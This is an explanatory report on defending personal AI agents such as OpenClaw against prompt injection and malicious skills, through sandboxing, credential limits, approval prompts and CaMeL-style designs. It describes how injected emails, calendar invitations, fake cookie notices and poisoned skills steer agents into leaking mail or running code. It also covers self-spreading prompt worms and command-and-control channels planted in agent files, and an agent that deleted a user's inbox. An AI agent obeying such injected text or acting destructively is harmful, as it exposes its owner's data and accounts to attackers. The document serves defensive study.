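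The simplest way to isolate the agent is to run it under a separate user account on the same computer. If that account has no administrator rights, the operating system stops the agent from opening the owner's private documents, saved passwords and keys. A virtual machine or a second computer provides stronger separation, because a flaw in the owner's operating system is less likely to give the agent access to the owner's files. The owner can also wipe either one after an attack. If the agent installed an infostealer there, the malware would find only what the owner had put on that machine.

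Running the agent on a second computer doesn't protect an email account, because the account is on the provider's servers and the agent's credentials open it from any computer. If a stranger sends the agent a message with instructions to forward password-reset links, the agent can still follow them.

Containers share the core of the host operating system, so they usually provide weaker separation than virtual machines, but they start faster and need less memory. According to the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the sandbox runs the agent's tools in a container while the gateway stays outside. By default, the container cannot access the owner's workspace or the network. OpenClaw also blocks connections from the container to system folders and common locations for access keys. The project warns that the sandbox is not a perfect barrier.

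Owners can choose which conversations use the sandbox. One setting covers every conversation, and another covers all except the owner's main chat. The second setting protects against strangers who write to the agent in a group chat. It does not help when the owner asks for a summary of new emails in the main chat, because text written by strangers then reaches an agent whose tools run outside the sandbox. Owners can also allow particular commands to run outside the sandbox, and an attacker who persuades the agent to use one of these bypasses it.

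A mail program inside the container needs network access and credentials for the mailbox. If the mail program runs outside the container, the container does not restrict it. In both cases the agent can read private messages, and a hostile email might cause it to send them out. The container still protects the rest of the computer, including the owner's photos.

Limiting the container's access to files and the network makes it more useful. The owner can share one folder with the agent and make it read-only, which prevents the agent from changing or deleting the files but not from leaking them. The owner can also allow connections only to approved websites, which would stop malware from uploading data to an unknown server. But many skills need the network, and each exception gives an attacker another possible route.

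An agent that can reach only the owner's mail provider can still email private data to an attacker, and a list of approved websites will not block the message. Chat services present the same problem. According to OpenClaw's October documentation, an agent with the messaging tool can by default send messages across different conversations and services, so text from a private email could leave through Telegram unless the owner restricts the tool.

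Short-lived credentials are less valuable to an attacker because a stolen key might expire within an hour, while a permanent one works until someone cancels it. Owners can also limit what a key permits. One Reddit user in the Akhond study suggested giving the agent its own GitHub token that could only propose changes to a project. Auth0, which provides login services, similarly recommends a separate bot for work, with its own credentials and no access to personal accounts.

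A read-only mailbox key stops the agent from forwarding or deleting messages, but the agent can still read password-reset links and may leak them through another tool. An expiry time helps little during an attack that runs through the agent, because the agent's key is still valid. If the agent checks mail all night, its key also has to be renewed. Software that renews it automatically must store a longer-lasting credential, which the owner should keep where the agent's tools cannot read it.

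An approval prompt asks the owner before the agent acts. It is the only one of these measures that uses the owner's knowledge of what they want, and it works well for rare and serious actions such as sending money. In the mail example, the owner would have a good chance of stopping the forwarded reset links if the prompt showed the full message and its recipient, but not if it only asked for permission to use the mail tool.

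As with changes to memory, frequent approval prompts may lead owners to approve without reading, and scheduled jobs can run when no one is there to answer. If only sending email needs approval, the agent can still read the mailbox and put what it finds in a web request. Approval therefore has to cover every way of sending data out, which makes the agent slower and more tiresome to use.

The safest way to give the agent email is still a separate mailbox, to which the owner forwards selected messages. The agent can then summarise a school newsletter, but it cannot search years of the owner's mail for a receipt.

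### OpenClaw 2.0 and NanoClaw

OpenClaw released version 2026.8.1, which it calls OpenClaw 2.0, on 30 August 2026. The sandbox is still off by default, and the independent review *OpenClaw 2.0 Makes Installation Easy* advises anyone whose agent can run code to turn it on. OpenClaw's introductory guide from about the same date warns that tools in the main chat run directly on the computer unless the owner sets up sandboxing.

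This was the project's largest update. According to OpenClaw's announcement, 933 people contributed more than 16,000 sets of changes, about half of all the project had ever accepted. The developers wanted to simplify installation and improve the browser interface. OpenClaw can now detect a new user's existing AI subscriptions, access keys and local models, and the user can finish setup by talking to the agent. A sandbox that needs Docker and blocks the network by default would make setup harder, which may be why it remains optional.

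The announcement lists security among the changes but gives no details, referring readers to separate release notes. Bangkila, who runs a web development company, recommends the update but criticises this omission in *OpenClaw 2.0*. He could not tell from the announcement whether skills still work with all of the owner's permissions. He is also concerned about a new feature that lets several people work with the same agent in a shared session. A malicious skill could now endanger the accounts of everyone who had connected something to the session, rather than just one person's.

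Two examples from the announcement show why the default matters. In the first, the agent watches an inbox for emails from a school and sends the important ones to the owner on Telegram. Even this simple task involves all three parts of the lethal trifecta. If the owner limits the agent to one Telegram conversation, an injected instruction can do little more than mislead the owner. In the second, the agent searches the owner's email for a receipt and sends the answer to a relative. This requires access to much more mail and permission to write to other people, so an injection could do far more harm.

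OpenClaw's security documentation has become more reassuring over the year. The January version of *Security* (2026) described the software as both a product and an experiment and warned that no setup was perfectly secure. The October version describes the defaults as conservative and tells owners who keep them that they are "in good shape". It says the gateway listens locally, most chat services make unknown senders pair with the agent first, and only approved groups can use it. It also recommends a command that checks an installation for unsafe settings.

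These defaults help owners who might otherwise leave the gateway open. But they mainly control who can contact the agent, not what the agent can do after it reads a hostile web page at the owner's request. An owner could keep them all and still run the agent's tools without a sandbox.

NanoClaw, another open-source personal agent, makes containers part of its basic design. OpenClaw's tools can run in containers too, so the main difference is that NanoClaw uses them by default. This better protects owners who never change a security setting. If an injected instruction gets past a command filter, the container can still keep it away from the owner's other files.

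That advantage depends on what the owner lets the container access. A NanoClaw user who shares a home folder with the container exposes that folder, and one who connects a mailbox faces the same risk of leaked or forwarded mail as an OpenClaw user. A well-configured OpenClaw sandbox could be stricter than a container with open network access. NanoClaw's design is safer mainly for people who would not have set up a sandbox themselves.

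### Who should run the software

OpenClaw's guidance from September 2026 allows a team to share one gateway if its members trust each other. It recommends separate gateways and credentials for people who don't trust each other, and ideally separate user accounts or computers. Members of a shared session also have to trust the skills and accounts that the others connect.

The maintainer Shadow gave an early warning to people who cannot use a command line, but the easier setup in version 2.0 will attract more of them. They are also the least likely to configure a container or notice an exposed gateway. The security company Sophos is much stricter and considers OpenClaw a research project that people can run safely only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. Anyone who followed this advice could test the software but could not let it manage their own email.

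In March 2026, China's government restricted OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. The case for a restriction is stronger in these workplaces than for a private individual, because an employee's mailbox contains the information of other people who have not agreed to the risk. A bank's computers may also give an agent access to systems that a home user doesn't have.

Such restrictions are hard to enforce if an organisation does not know where the software is running. Oasis warns that many companies have OpenClaw on developers' computers without their IT departments' knowledge, and recommends taking an inventory of installations first. Banning OpenClaw from office computers would also not cover an agent at home that an employee had connected to a work mailbox.

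## Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Isolation limits what a deceived agent can reach, and training makes the model harder to deceive. Other researchers assume that some attacks will still deceive the model, so they design the software around it to keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. In tests, these designs have stopped nearly all injected instructions, but agents built this way also complete fewer of their owners' tasks. The designs protect much less against malicious skills, because an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions.

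The six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm. In the simplest design, the model only translates a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the result. A shop's chatbot could use this design to send customers a link to their last order. Nothing the action returns can mislead the model, but the agent could not summarise email, because the model would have to read the messages.

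### Planning before reading

A plan-then-execute agent can do more. It writes its list of steps from the owner's request before it reads anything else, and its software then allows only those steps. If the owner asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read today's calendar and then email the result to the boss's address. If a stranger's calendar invitation contains an instruction to forward password-reset links, the agent cannot obey it, because no step in the plan searches the mailbox.

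The stranger's text can still change the values that pass from one step to the next. Here it could rewrite the body of the email, though not the recipient, whom the owner chose. But if the owner asks the agent to pay an electrician's invoice, the plan has to take the amount and the account number from the invoice, so whoever wrote the invoice controls both. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which software also checks the plan, before any step runs, against rules about where data may go.

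Developers can also restrict what a model can output about a document. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that collects the month's invoices for an accounting department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a hostile file is wrongly sent to the accountants, and its author could also have reached them by submitting a real invoice.

A fixed plan covers only one request, so an attack can still take effect on a later one. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes hostile text that leaves an instruction in the conversation to act when the user later says something ordinary, such as "thanks". That message starts a new plan, and a model that can see the earlier conversation reads the attacker's instruction while planning. In 2025 researchers used this trick in a calendar invitation to make Google Assistant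 open a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim. To prevent this, the model that makes the plan must not see outside content retrieved during earlier tasks.

### Two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the owner's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, and the privileged model sees only a label such as "email summary 1". To show the owner the summary, the software replaces the label with the text.

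The reader agent that OpenClaw recommends for incoming mail is less strict, because the main agent reads its summary. A label carries no instructions.

The quarantined model can still return a false value, which the privileged model will pass on without seeing. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) pointed out this weakness and introduced CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). CaMeL keeps the two models and adds software that tracks where every value came from.

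### One request through CaMeL

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the system with an example from the paper. The owner asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

The privileged model receives this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, a language most models already write well. The program finds the latest notes, uses the quarantined model to extract the document's name and Bob's email address, fetches the document and sends it to that address. The privileged model writes the whole program without receiving any of the notes.

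An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and tags each value with its source and who may read it. When the quarantined model extracts an address from the notes, the interpreter records that the address came from the notes. A value computed from several others inherits their tags.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is code that checks the tool, the values it will receive and their tags, and allows or denies the call. A policy for sending email might require that the recipient have permission to read the attachment. If Bob has permission to read the document, the email goes out as usual.

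Suppose an attacker has added a sentence to the notes that tells any model reading them to give a different address as Bob's. The quarantined model may return that address. The attacker still cannadd a step that searches the mailbox, because the privileged model wrote the program before the notes were opened. But if the system had only these two models, the document would go to the attacker. In CaMeL, the policy does not allow the email because the new address does not belong to anyone allowed to read the document. The interpreter either blocks the email or asks the owner, who can see the strange address and refuse.

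The same check would help if the attacker had instead changed the document's name so that the program fetched the owner's tax return. Bob's address would be genuine, but he would have no permission to read the tax return.

The interpreter cannot distinguish Bob's real address from a fake one, because both came from the notes and count as untrusted. If the owner has never listed Bob as a contact or shared the document with him, the owner will have to confirm Bob's real address too. CaMeL depends on good policies, and sometimes on the owner reading the confirmation request before answering it.

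The division of labour also benefits privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the owner's computer could do the quarantined work, and the company hosting the privileged model would see only the request. Small models are easier to steer with injected text, but that matters less when the model has no tools.

### Results on AgentDojo

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, with attacks hidden in the data that tools return. They claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a later comparison in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. But with no attack under way, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, which lets the model choose each step after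 it sees the result of the last.

The figure of 29 may be unfairly low, because it comes from a rival's adaptation of CaMeL and the system is sensitive to its setup. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions do not specify the format of each tool's output. Most agents can work out the format by looking at the output, but CaMeL has to write its program before it sees any, so the researchers added the missing details. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is much more favourable and describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an undefended agent's, but it gives no figures to support this.

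Peters-Gill and colleagues tested attacks with and without CaMeL on a version of the benchmark where a coordinating agent assigns parts of each task to specialised agents. The table shows the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model. Multi-CaMeL is their extension of CaMeL to several agents.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
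| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies, so these results show what the fixed program achieves on its own. Flash Lite's low rate without CaMeL probably doesn't mean it is good at resisting attacks, since it also failed about three-quarters of the ordinary tasks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might succeed. The argument for using CaMeL with such a model is that CaMeL should also stop attacks nobody has tried yet, but a benchmark of known attacks cannot measure that protection.

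The protection made the agents less capable. On a second benchmark, with 112 tasks about industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures happened because the agent had committed to a program too early. An ordinary agent that opens the meeting notes and finds that the document has moved can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that possibility.

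### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks in the table that got past CaMeL all exploited the way agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The owner asks the coordinating agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. A database agent retrieves the records, one of which contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider. Neither of these agents follows the instruction, because their privileged models never receive the records.

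The coordinating agent then asks a third agent to send the summary and includes the summary's text in the request. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model reads the attacker's instruction and writes a program that sends both the Slack message and the email.

The researchers prove that this weakness is general. Some request will let untrusted text change an agent's plan in any system that has at least two agents, a tool that returns untrusted data, and users who can ask agents to pass results along. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. On the industrial tasks, these changes lowered success by a further 3.2 points on average.

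OpenClaw's labels on messages between agents offer less protection than these separate channels, because the receiving model still reads the text.

### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the program and that values go only where the policies allow, but not that the values are true. A hostile email can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, and the owner may act on it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists such manipulated output as one of three gaps, along with side channels and trust in the owner's first request. If the owner pastes text from a website into that request, the privileged model reads it directly. The paper proposes filtering requests and outputs, but filters, like other detectors, can miss attacks.

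A side channel reveals information without sending it openly. Suppose a program sets a reply to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a private email mentions a job offer. If the email doesn't mention one, CaMeL's interpreter can treat the "no" as unconnected to the email because the step that would have changed it never ran. But whoever receives the reply still learns something about the email. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) identified this gap. They consider a single leak of this size unremarkable, but found that repeated failures can reveal more, since CaMeL can try again after a failed run.

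*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches a similar result with formal proofs. Tags protected one plan examined in the paper, but tags that follow only the data do not protect every plan with branches. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tags values affected by a branch, should close this gap, although the proofs do not cover it.

Someone also has to write the policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden and the familiar problem of users getting too many approval prompts. Willison, who has worked on software security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about policies. A personal agent would need good default policies, and its developers would have to write them without knowing what each owner considers private.

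Each policy also checks only one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds software that checks the whole program before it runs. One of its rules requires a security agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT rejects the program at the start and reports what is missing to the privileged model so that the model can write a better one. Its analysis of loops is conservative, so it may also reject some safe programs. An OpenClaw owner might want a similar rule that requires a backup before the agent deletes many files.

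### Agents that operate a screen

CaMeL is hardest to apply to agents that click and type like a person, because they normally look at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write one program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19 per cent, so planning ahead can also help an agent that would otherwise lose track of its task.

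Attackers can exploit the alternative steps in an agent's program. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already contained a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's website. In this attack, which the researchers call branch steering, the attacker chooses which of the planned steps the agent takes without adding any new ones.

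Policies help little here. A policy for sending email can check the recipient, but a click at a given point on the screen might close a window or approve a payment. The researchers compared the screen with the page's underlying code and used another model for a second opinion. They treat both checks as only making attacks less likely, whereas the fixed program guarantees which steps can run.

### What these defences cost

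Brodt and colleagues rate many defences by how much each restricts the agent and how much work it requires. The table gives their ratings for six. They cite CaMeL as an example of separating instructions from data.

| Defence | Loss of usability | Effort to deploy | Effort to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for injected text | Low | Low | High |
| Marking untrusted text | Low | Low | Low |
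| Plan-then-execute | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Asking the user to confirm | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Separating instructions from data | High | High | Medium |
| Sandboxing | High | High | Low |

Marking untrusted text reduces usability the least, but the researchers say it only makes attacks less likely. Of the six defences, they class only the two that greatly reduce usability as preventing attacks. They conclude that every mechanism that prevents attacks also significantly restricts what the system can do.

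These ratings are the researchers' judgements on a three-point scale, which is too coarse to show whether a drawback is shrinking. The results on industrial tasks suggest that CaMeL's may be, since the strongest models lost the least. The ratings also describe the system builder's work. If OpenClaw's developers adopted CaMeL, owners wouldn't have to do the redesign themselves but would still have to live with the policies. The medium rating for maintenance may be optimistic for OpenClaw, because developers have to connect every new tool to the controlling model, and OpenClaw owners add tools all the time.

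### How far this suits OpenClaw

Scheduled jobs suit these designs best because their steps rarely change. In Walsh's attack on an hourly mail summary, the agent copied a stranger's claim into its memory and later altered the script that fetched the mail. A plan that only reads new messages, summarises them and sends the summary to the owner would have had no step for either action, though the attacker could still have falsified the summary.

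These designs handle open-ended requests poorly. An agent that has to find out why a website is down must read the error logs before it can choose its next step. If the owner asks it to do whatever the accountant's email requests, the steps are in untrusted text, which Foerster and colleagues call a fundamental limitation of these designs. FIDES, a related system, has its privileged model choose one action at a time instead of writing a complete program. This is more flexible, but the model still cannot read the results it might need to decide what to do.

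Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower purposes, such as an email and calendar assistant that could use either a fixed plan or two models. An OpenClaw owner could follow this advice by running a restricted agent for the mailbox and a separate, unrestricted one with no access to anything private.

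OpenClaw's broad standing permissions are another obstacle. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the agent combines ordinary tools to read a private key, compress the file and upload it. CaMeL's tags would follow the key through all three steps, and a policy could stop the upload. But an agent with a command line could do all three in one command, and the interpreter would receive only a line of text. The owner would have to replace the command line with narrower tools or run it in a sandbox without access to private files.

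Policies outside the model would also prevent some accidents. Ying and colleagues recount a case in which OpenClaw shortened a long conversation to save space and lost the owner's instruction not to delete any emails. The agent then deleted the entire inbox. A policy on the delete tool would have remained in force, because it is not part of the conversation. The researchers propose a layered defence for OpenClaw that includes checks on the agent's plans and actions, but as of March 2026 they had only begun to implement it.

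Malicious skills are harder to defend against. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL trusts the system prompt as well as the owner's request, and OpenClaw's system prompt includes skill descriptions. If CaMeL's privileged model read a malicious SKILL.md, it could write the attacker's steps into the program, and the interpreter would treat them as the owner's. In one test of OpenClaw by Deng and colleagues, a poisoned skill took over a harmless request and returned output the attacker had chosen. MEMORY.md raises the same problem because it is also part of the system prompt.

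If the quarantined model were the only model that could read SKILL.md, the skill could not control the agent's actions, but the agent also could not learn from it how to do a task, which is the purpose of most skills. OpenClaw could instead treat each skill as a tool with fixed inputs and outputs, but skill authors would then have to write a program where a page of advice is now enough. The interpreter also cannot track what happens inside such a program, so the program would need to run in a sandbox.

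CaMeL's policies would still offer some protection, because they apply even when an attacker has corrupted the plan. If a weather skill caused the privileged model to try to email the owner's passwords to a stranger, a policy on who may read the passwords could block the message. Such a policy could not have stopped the ClawHavoc infections in which owners pasted the command into a terminal themselves. It also would not have caught money-radar, which did not need to send private data anywhere.

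## How far the comparison with malware holds

People who compare attacks on personal agents with malware may mean that malicious skills deliver ordinary malware, as they did in the ClawHavoc campaign. Or they may mean that instructions to a language model can themselves behave like malware by surviving a restart, receiving new orders and spreading to other victims. Researchers have made injected instructions do each of these things in tests, some of them on OpenClaw, but there is little evidence so far that attackers have done so.

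The ordinary malware is often copied from older attacks. Guo and colleagues compared a malicious skill called math-calculator with a malicious package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Both opened a reverse shell with the same code, except for the attacker's address. They also traced the fake prerequisite to phishing emails that tell people to install an urgent update. In these cases the skill is a new way to deliver an old kind of program, which security software can still catch when it reaches the computer.

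### Promptware and other injection attacks

*The Promptware Kill Chain* makes the main case for treating the instructions themselves as malware. Brodt and colleagues define promptware as text, images or audio engineered to behave like malware by exploiting an application's language model. Promptware does harm through the information, permissions and functions the application already has. The definition excludes attacks on ordinary software flaws, even when they have the same result. The web page that guessed the OpenClaw gateway's password was therefore not promptware, although it could take over the agent.

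Like the NCSC, the researchers object to the comparison with SQL injection. They think it also understates the harm, because recent attacks can persist, spread and control devices in a victim's home.

Their paper also compares prompt injection with script injection, in which the attacker's code runs inside an application such as a web page, and command injection, in which it runs as a command to the operating system. SQL injection typically affects only a database, while prompt injection can affect every account, file and device the application can use. Script injection is the most similar to prompt injection, because it also takes over an application and can lead to the attacker's code running on the computer. Of these attacks, only prompt injection can give a different result each time someone tries it.

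### The seven stages

A kill chain divides an attack into stages so that defenders can try to stop it at each one. The defence company Lockheed Martin published a well-known version for conventional attacks in 2011. Brodt and colleagues adapted the idea to language models and named seven stages.

The initial access stage is the prompt injection. It is complete once the attacker's text is in the model's context, whether or not the model follows it.

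Privilege escalation means jailbreaking, or getting the model to do something it was trained to refuse or instructed to refuse in its system prompt. In conventional attacks the term means gaining more rights on a computer, but a jailbreak leaves the agent's rights unchanged and only changes what the model will do with them. An attacker can skip this stage by asking for something the model would do without a jailbreak.

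During reconnaissance, the injected text makes the model identify the files, tools and services it can reach and select its next action. Conventional attackers usually carry out reconnaissance before they break in.

Persistence means the instructions last beyond a single response. The paper distinguishes text that the application has to retrieve again, such as an old email, from text in long-term memory, which it loads every time.

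Command and control lets the attacker send new instructions after the attack has begun. It requires persistence and an application that fetches external content, such as a web page the attacker can edit.

Lateral movement spreads the attack to other programs on the same device, to other agents or to other people. Actions on objective are the harmful acts the attacker intended, such as stealing data, transferring money or running a program.

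In an article for Lawfare, a site about law and security, Brodt and colleagues apply the stages to the calendar attack on Google Assistant. The invitation gave the attacker access and persistence, opening Zoom counted as lateral movement, and streaming the victim's video was the objective. The attack involved no reconnaissance or command and control. The researchers accept that attackers can skip, merge or reorder stages, and offer the model as an aid to thinking, not a strict classification.

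### Thirty-six attacks, mostly demonstrations

Brodt and colleagues applied the model to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The table shows how many stages each attack reached.

| Period | Attacks | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 15 |

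No attack passed five stages. The paper's summary table lists 22 attacks with at least four stages, which matches a row-by-row count of the stages in its list of attacks. The abstract gives the total as "at least twenty-one" and the introduction as at least 15.

The researchers conclude that attacks have steadily come to cover more stages. But most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the sample includes only three attacks from 2023. The share of attacks with four or more stages then rose from 58 to 71 per cent. The researchers selected prominent cases, and choosing a few different ones could have erased that difference. Applications also gained memory and tools during this period, which gave attackers more stages to reach.

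The count also depends on a broad definition of persistence. Nine of the 17 attacks counted as persistent relied on text that stayed in a mailbox, document or similar store until the application retrieved it. Few people would say that a conventional virus had persisted because the email carrying it was still in the inbox. If those nine attacks were not counted as persistent, the number of attacks reaching four stages would fall from 22 to 17.

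Most of the 36 entries are researchers' demonstrations, so they show what is possible rather than what attackers usually do. One exception is the Freysa case of November 2024, which reached only three stages. In that case, someone persuaded an AI agent to hand over cryptocurrency worth $47,000 on the 482nd attempt.

Only two attacks achieved command and control through prompts alone. In the ChatGPT ZombAI demonstration of October 2024, a researcher planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it keep checking GitHub for new commands. In the Reprompt attack of January 2026, Microsoft Copilot kept fetching new prompts from an attacker's server, but only within one session. Other attacks used a prompt to install conventional malware, which then received the attacker's commands.

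HiddenLayer's *Exploring the security risks of AI assistants like OpenClaw* describes a later demonstration in which a web page makes OpenClaw store instructions in HEARTBEAT.md, the file for its periodic checks, and then wait for commands from the attacker's server. Another later demonstration, Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, presents a prompt-based command-and-control system and adopts the word "promptware" for such attacks.

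### Prompts that spread themselves

A computer worm copies itself from one machine to another. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (March 2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described a prompt that did something similar among email assistants. They called it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (2024), the prompt makes a model repeat it in its output, do something harmful and pass it on to other agents. The researchers used it to send spam and steal personal data.

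The attack began with a hostile email to the victim. When the victim later asked the assistant to draft a message, the assistant could retrieve that email and copy its instructions into the draft, along with private information. Once the victim sent the message, the recipient's assistant could do the same. In the Lawfare article, Brodt and colleagues describe this spread as sublinear, so it was much slower than the explosive growth of famous worms. The spread also depended on people continuing to write emails.

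In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) criticised the Morris II tests for using simplified assistants and ran their own tests on an unmodified copy of OpenClaw in an isolated network. A trial counted as a success only if the hostile instructions got into the agent's AGENTS.md file, caused a harmful action after a restart, and appeared in a later message the agent sent to others. This happened in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40 per cent with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent with Minimax-M2.5.

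The instructions reached new agents through a web page, a malicious skill or a direct message. Skills worked best, with a success rate of 82 per cent. In a separate test, the researchers tracked the infection for up to five steps. It travelled an average of 4.8 steps through skills and 4.1 through web pages, but only 3.0 through direct messages, because each model's rewording gradually weakened the instructions.

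These results show that a prompt can spread between real OpenClaw agents, but not how fast it would spread outside a laboratory. The researchers planted the first infection, and no owner was reading the messages. They did not test models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Their projection that at least 95 per cent of 40,000 agents could become infected assumes that each agent meets five others in every round and that owners rarely clean up infected agents. Most personal agents probably exchange far more messages with their owners than with other agents.

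*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports another worm, which spread between different agent programs through the files they store, without any human action. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), by contrast, is a conventional program that carries its own language model and uses it to find and exploit flaws in other computers, whether or not they have an AI agent.

### The earlier cases stage by stage

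The table applies the seven stages to five of the attacks described earlier. Italics mark steps that relied on ordinary programs or software flaws instead of instructions to a model. The Cline column assumes that the injection led to the theft, which is likely but unproven.

| Stage | ClawHavoc | Cline | Walsh's emails | Money-radar | Gateway takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Fake prerequisite in a skill | Title of a bug report | Hostile emails | Skill the owner installed | *Guessed password* |
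| Privilege escalation | *Fake password window* | None needed | False claim that an address was internal | None needed | *Automatic approval as a trusted device* |
| Reconnaissance | None known | None known | None by the agent | None | *Access to settings and logs* |
| Persistence | *Scheduled jobs in some skills* | *Altered packages in a shared cache* | False memories and *an altered script* | The installed skill | None shown |
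| Command and control | *Connection to the attackers' server* | None known | Further emails | Product list the publisher could edit | *Orders through the gateway* |
| Lateral movement | None known | *From the bot's computer to the publishing job* | None | None | *Commands on connected devices* |
| Actions on objective | *Theft of passwords and wallet keys* | *Stolen token and unwanted software* | Private mail sent to the attacker | Affiliate commissions | Control of the agent |

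Walsh's attack is the clearest example of promptware here. It reaches five stages, the most of any attack in the 2026 review, and relies on instructions for nearly all of them. But Walsh carried it out as a demonstration. In ClawHavoc and Cline, the two cases where attackers caused real harm with conventional software, instructions to a person or a model mattered mainly at the start.

The number of stages is a poor measure of danger. Money-radar reaches four stages, as many as the Cline attack, although it only earned commissions for its publisher. The gateway takeover reaches six without using promptware to get in. Several entries also depend on debatable judgments, such as whether an installed skill counts as persistence or an edited product list counts as a new order.

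Researchers can describe these attacks in stages without calling them "promptware". MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, used its general framework for attacks on AI systems to examine OpenClaw. Its cases include HiddenLayer's injected instructions and an attack that combined flaws in the gateway with unsafe settings.

### Where the analogy is weak

Injected instructions may work once and fail the next time, whereas a conventional program usually does the same thing each time it runs under the same conditions. In *AgentWorm*, a single attempt against DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 54 per cent of the time, and allowing up to three attempts raised the rate to 78 per cent.

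The model also makes a large difference to whether an attack succeeds. Models often guess the wrong name for a skill, so an attacker can publish a malicious skill under that name and wait for agents to install it. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on the same version of OpenClaw with different models. The attacker's code ran in 4 of 10 trials with GPT-5.4 Codex, 8 of 10 with Claude Opus 4.6 and all 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten trials are too few for precise rates, but the first and last results are far apart.

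This unpredictability makes promptware less reliable than most programs, but some malware attacks are unreliable too. Phishing emails work on only some recipients, and attackers make up for this by sending more.

Promptware also has no fixed code for a scanner to match, because an attacker can express the same instruction in many ways. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that searching for known phrases fails when two attacks have the same structure but no words in common. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (2026) describes skills that contain no malicious program but lead the agent to write one.

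Conventional malware can also change its form, which is why Brodt and colleagues borrow the term "polymorphic" for promptware. The analogy holds in this respect, but the usual remedy works less well against promptware. Defenders can still look for harmful actions, such as sending an access key to an unknown server, regardless of how the attacker worded the instruction.

Promptware also differs from ordinary malware in that it acts through a program the owner chose to install and grant permissions to. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes this weakness as a consequence of OpenClaw's power to act as the user, not a temporary bug. Ordinary trojans also misuse the permissions of the person who runs them, but security software can delete a trojan without removing anything the owner wants. With promptware, the owner wants to keep the agent and remove only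 the hostile text.

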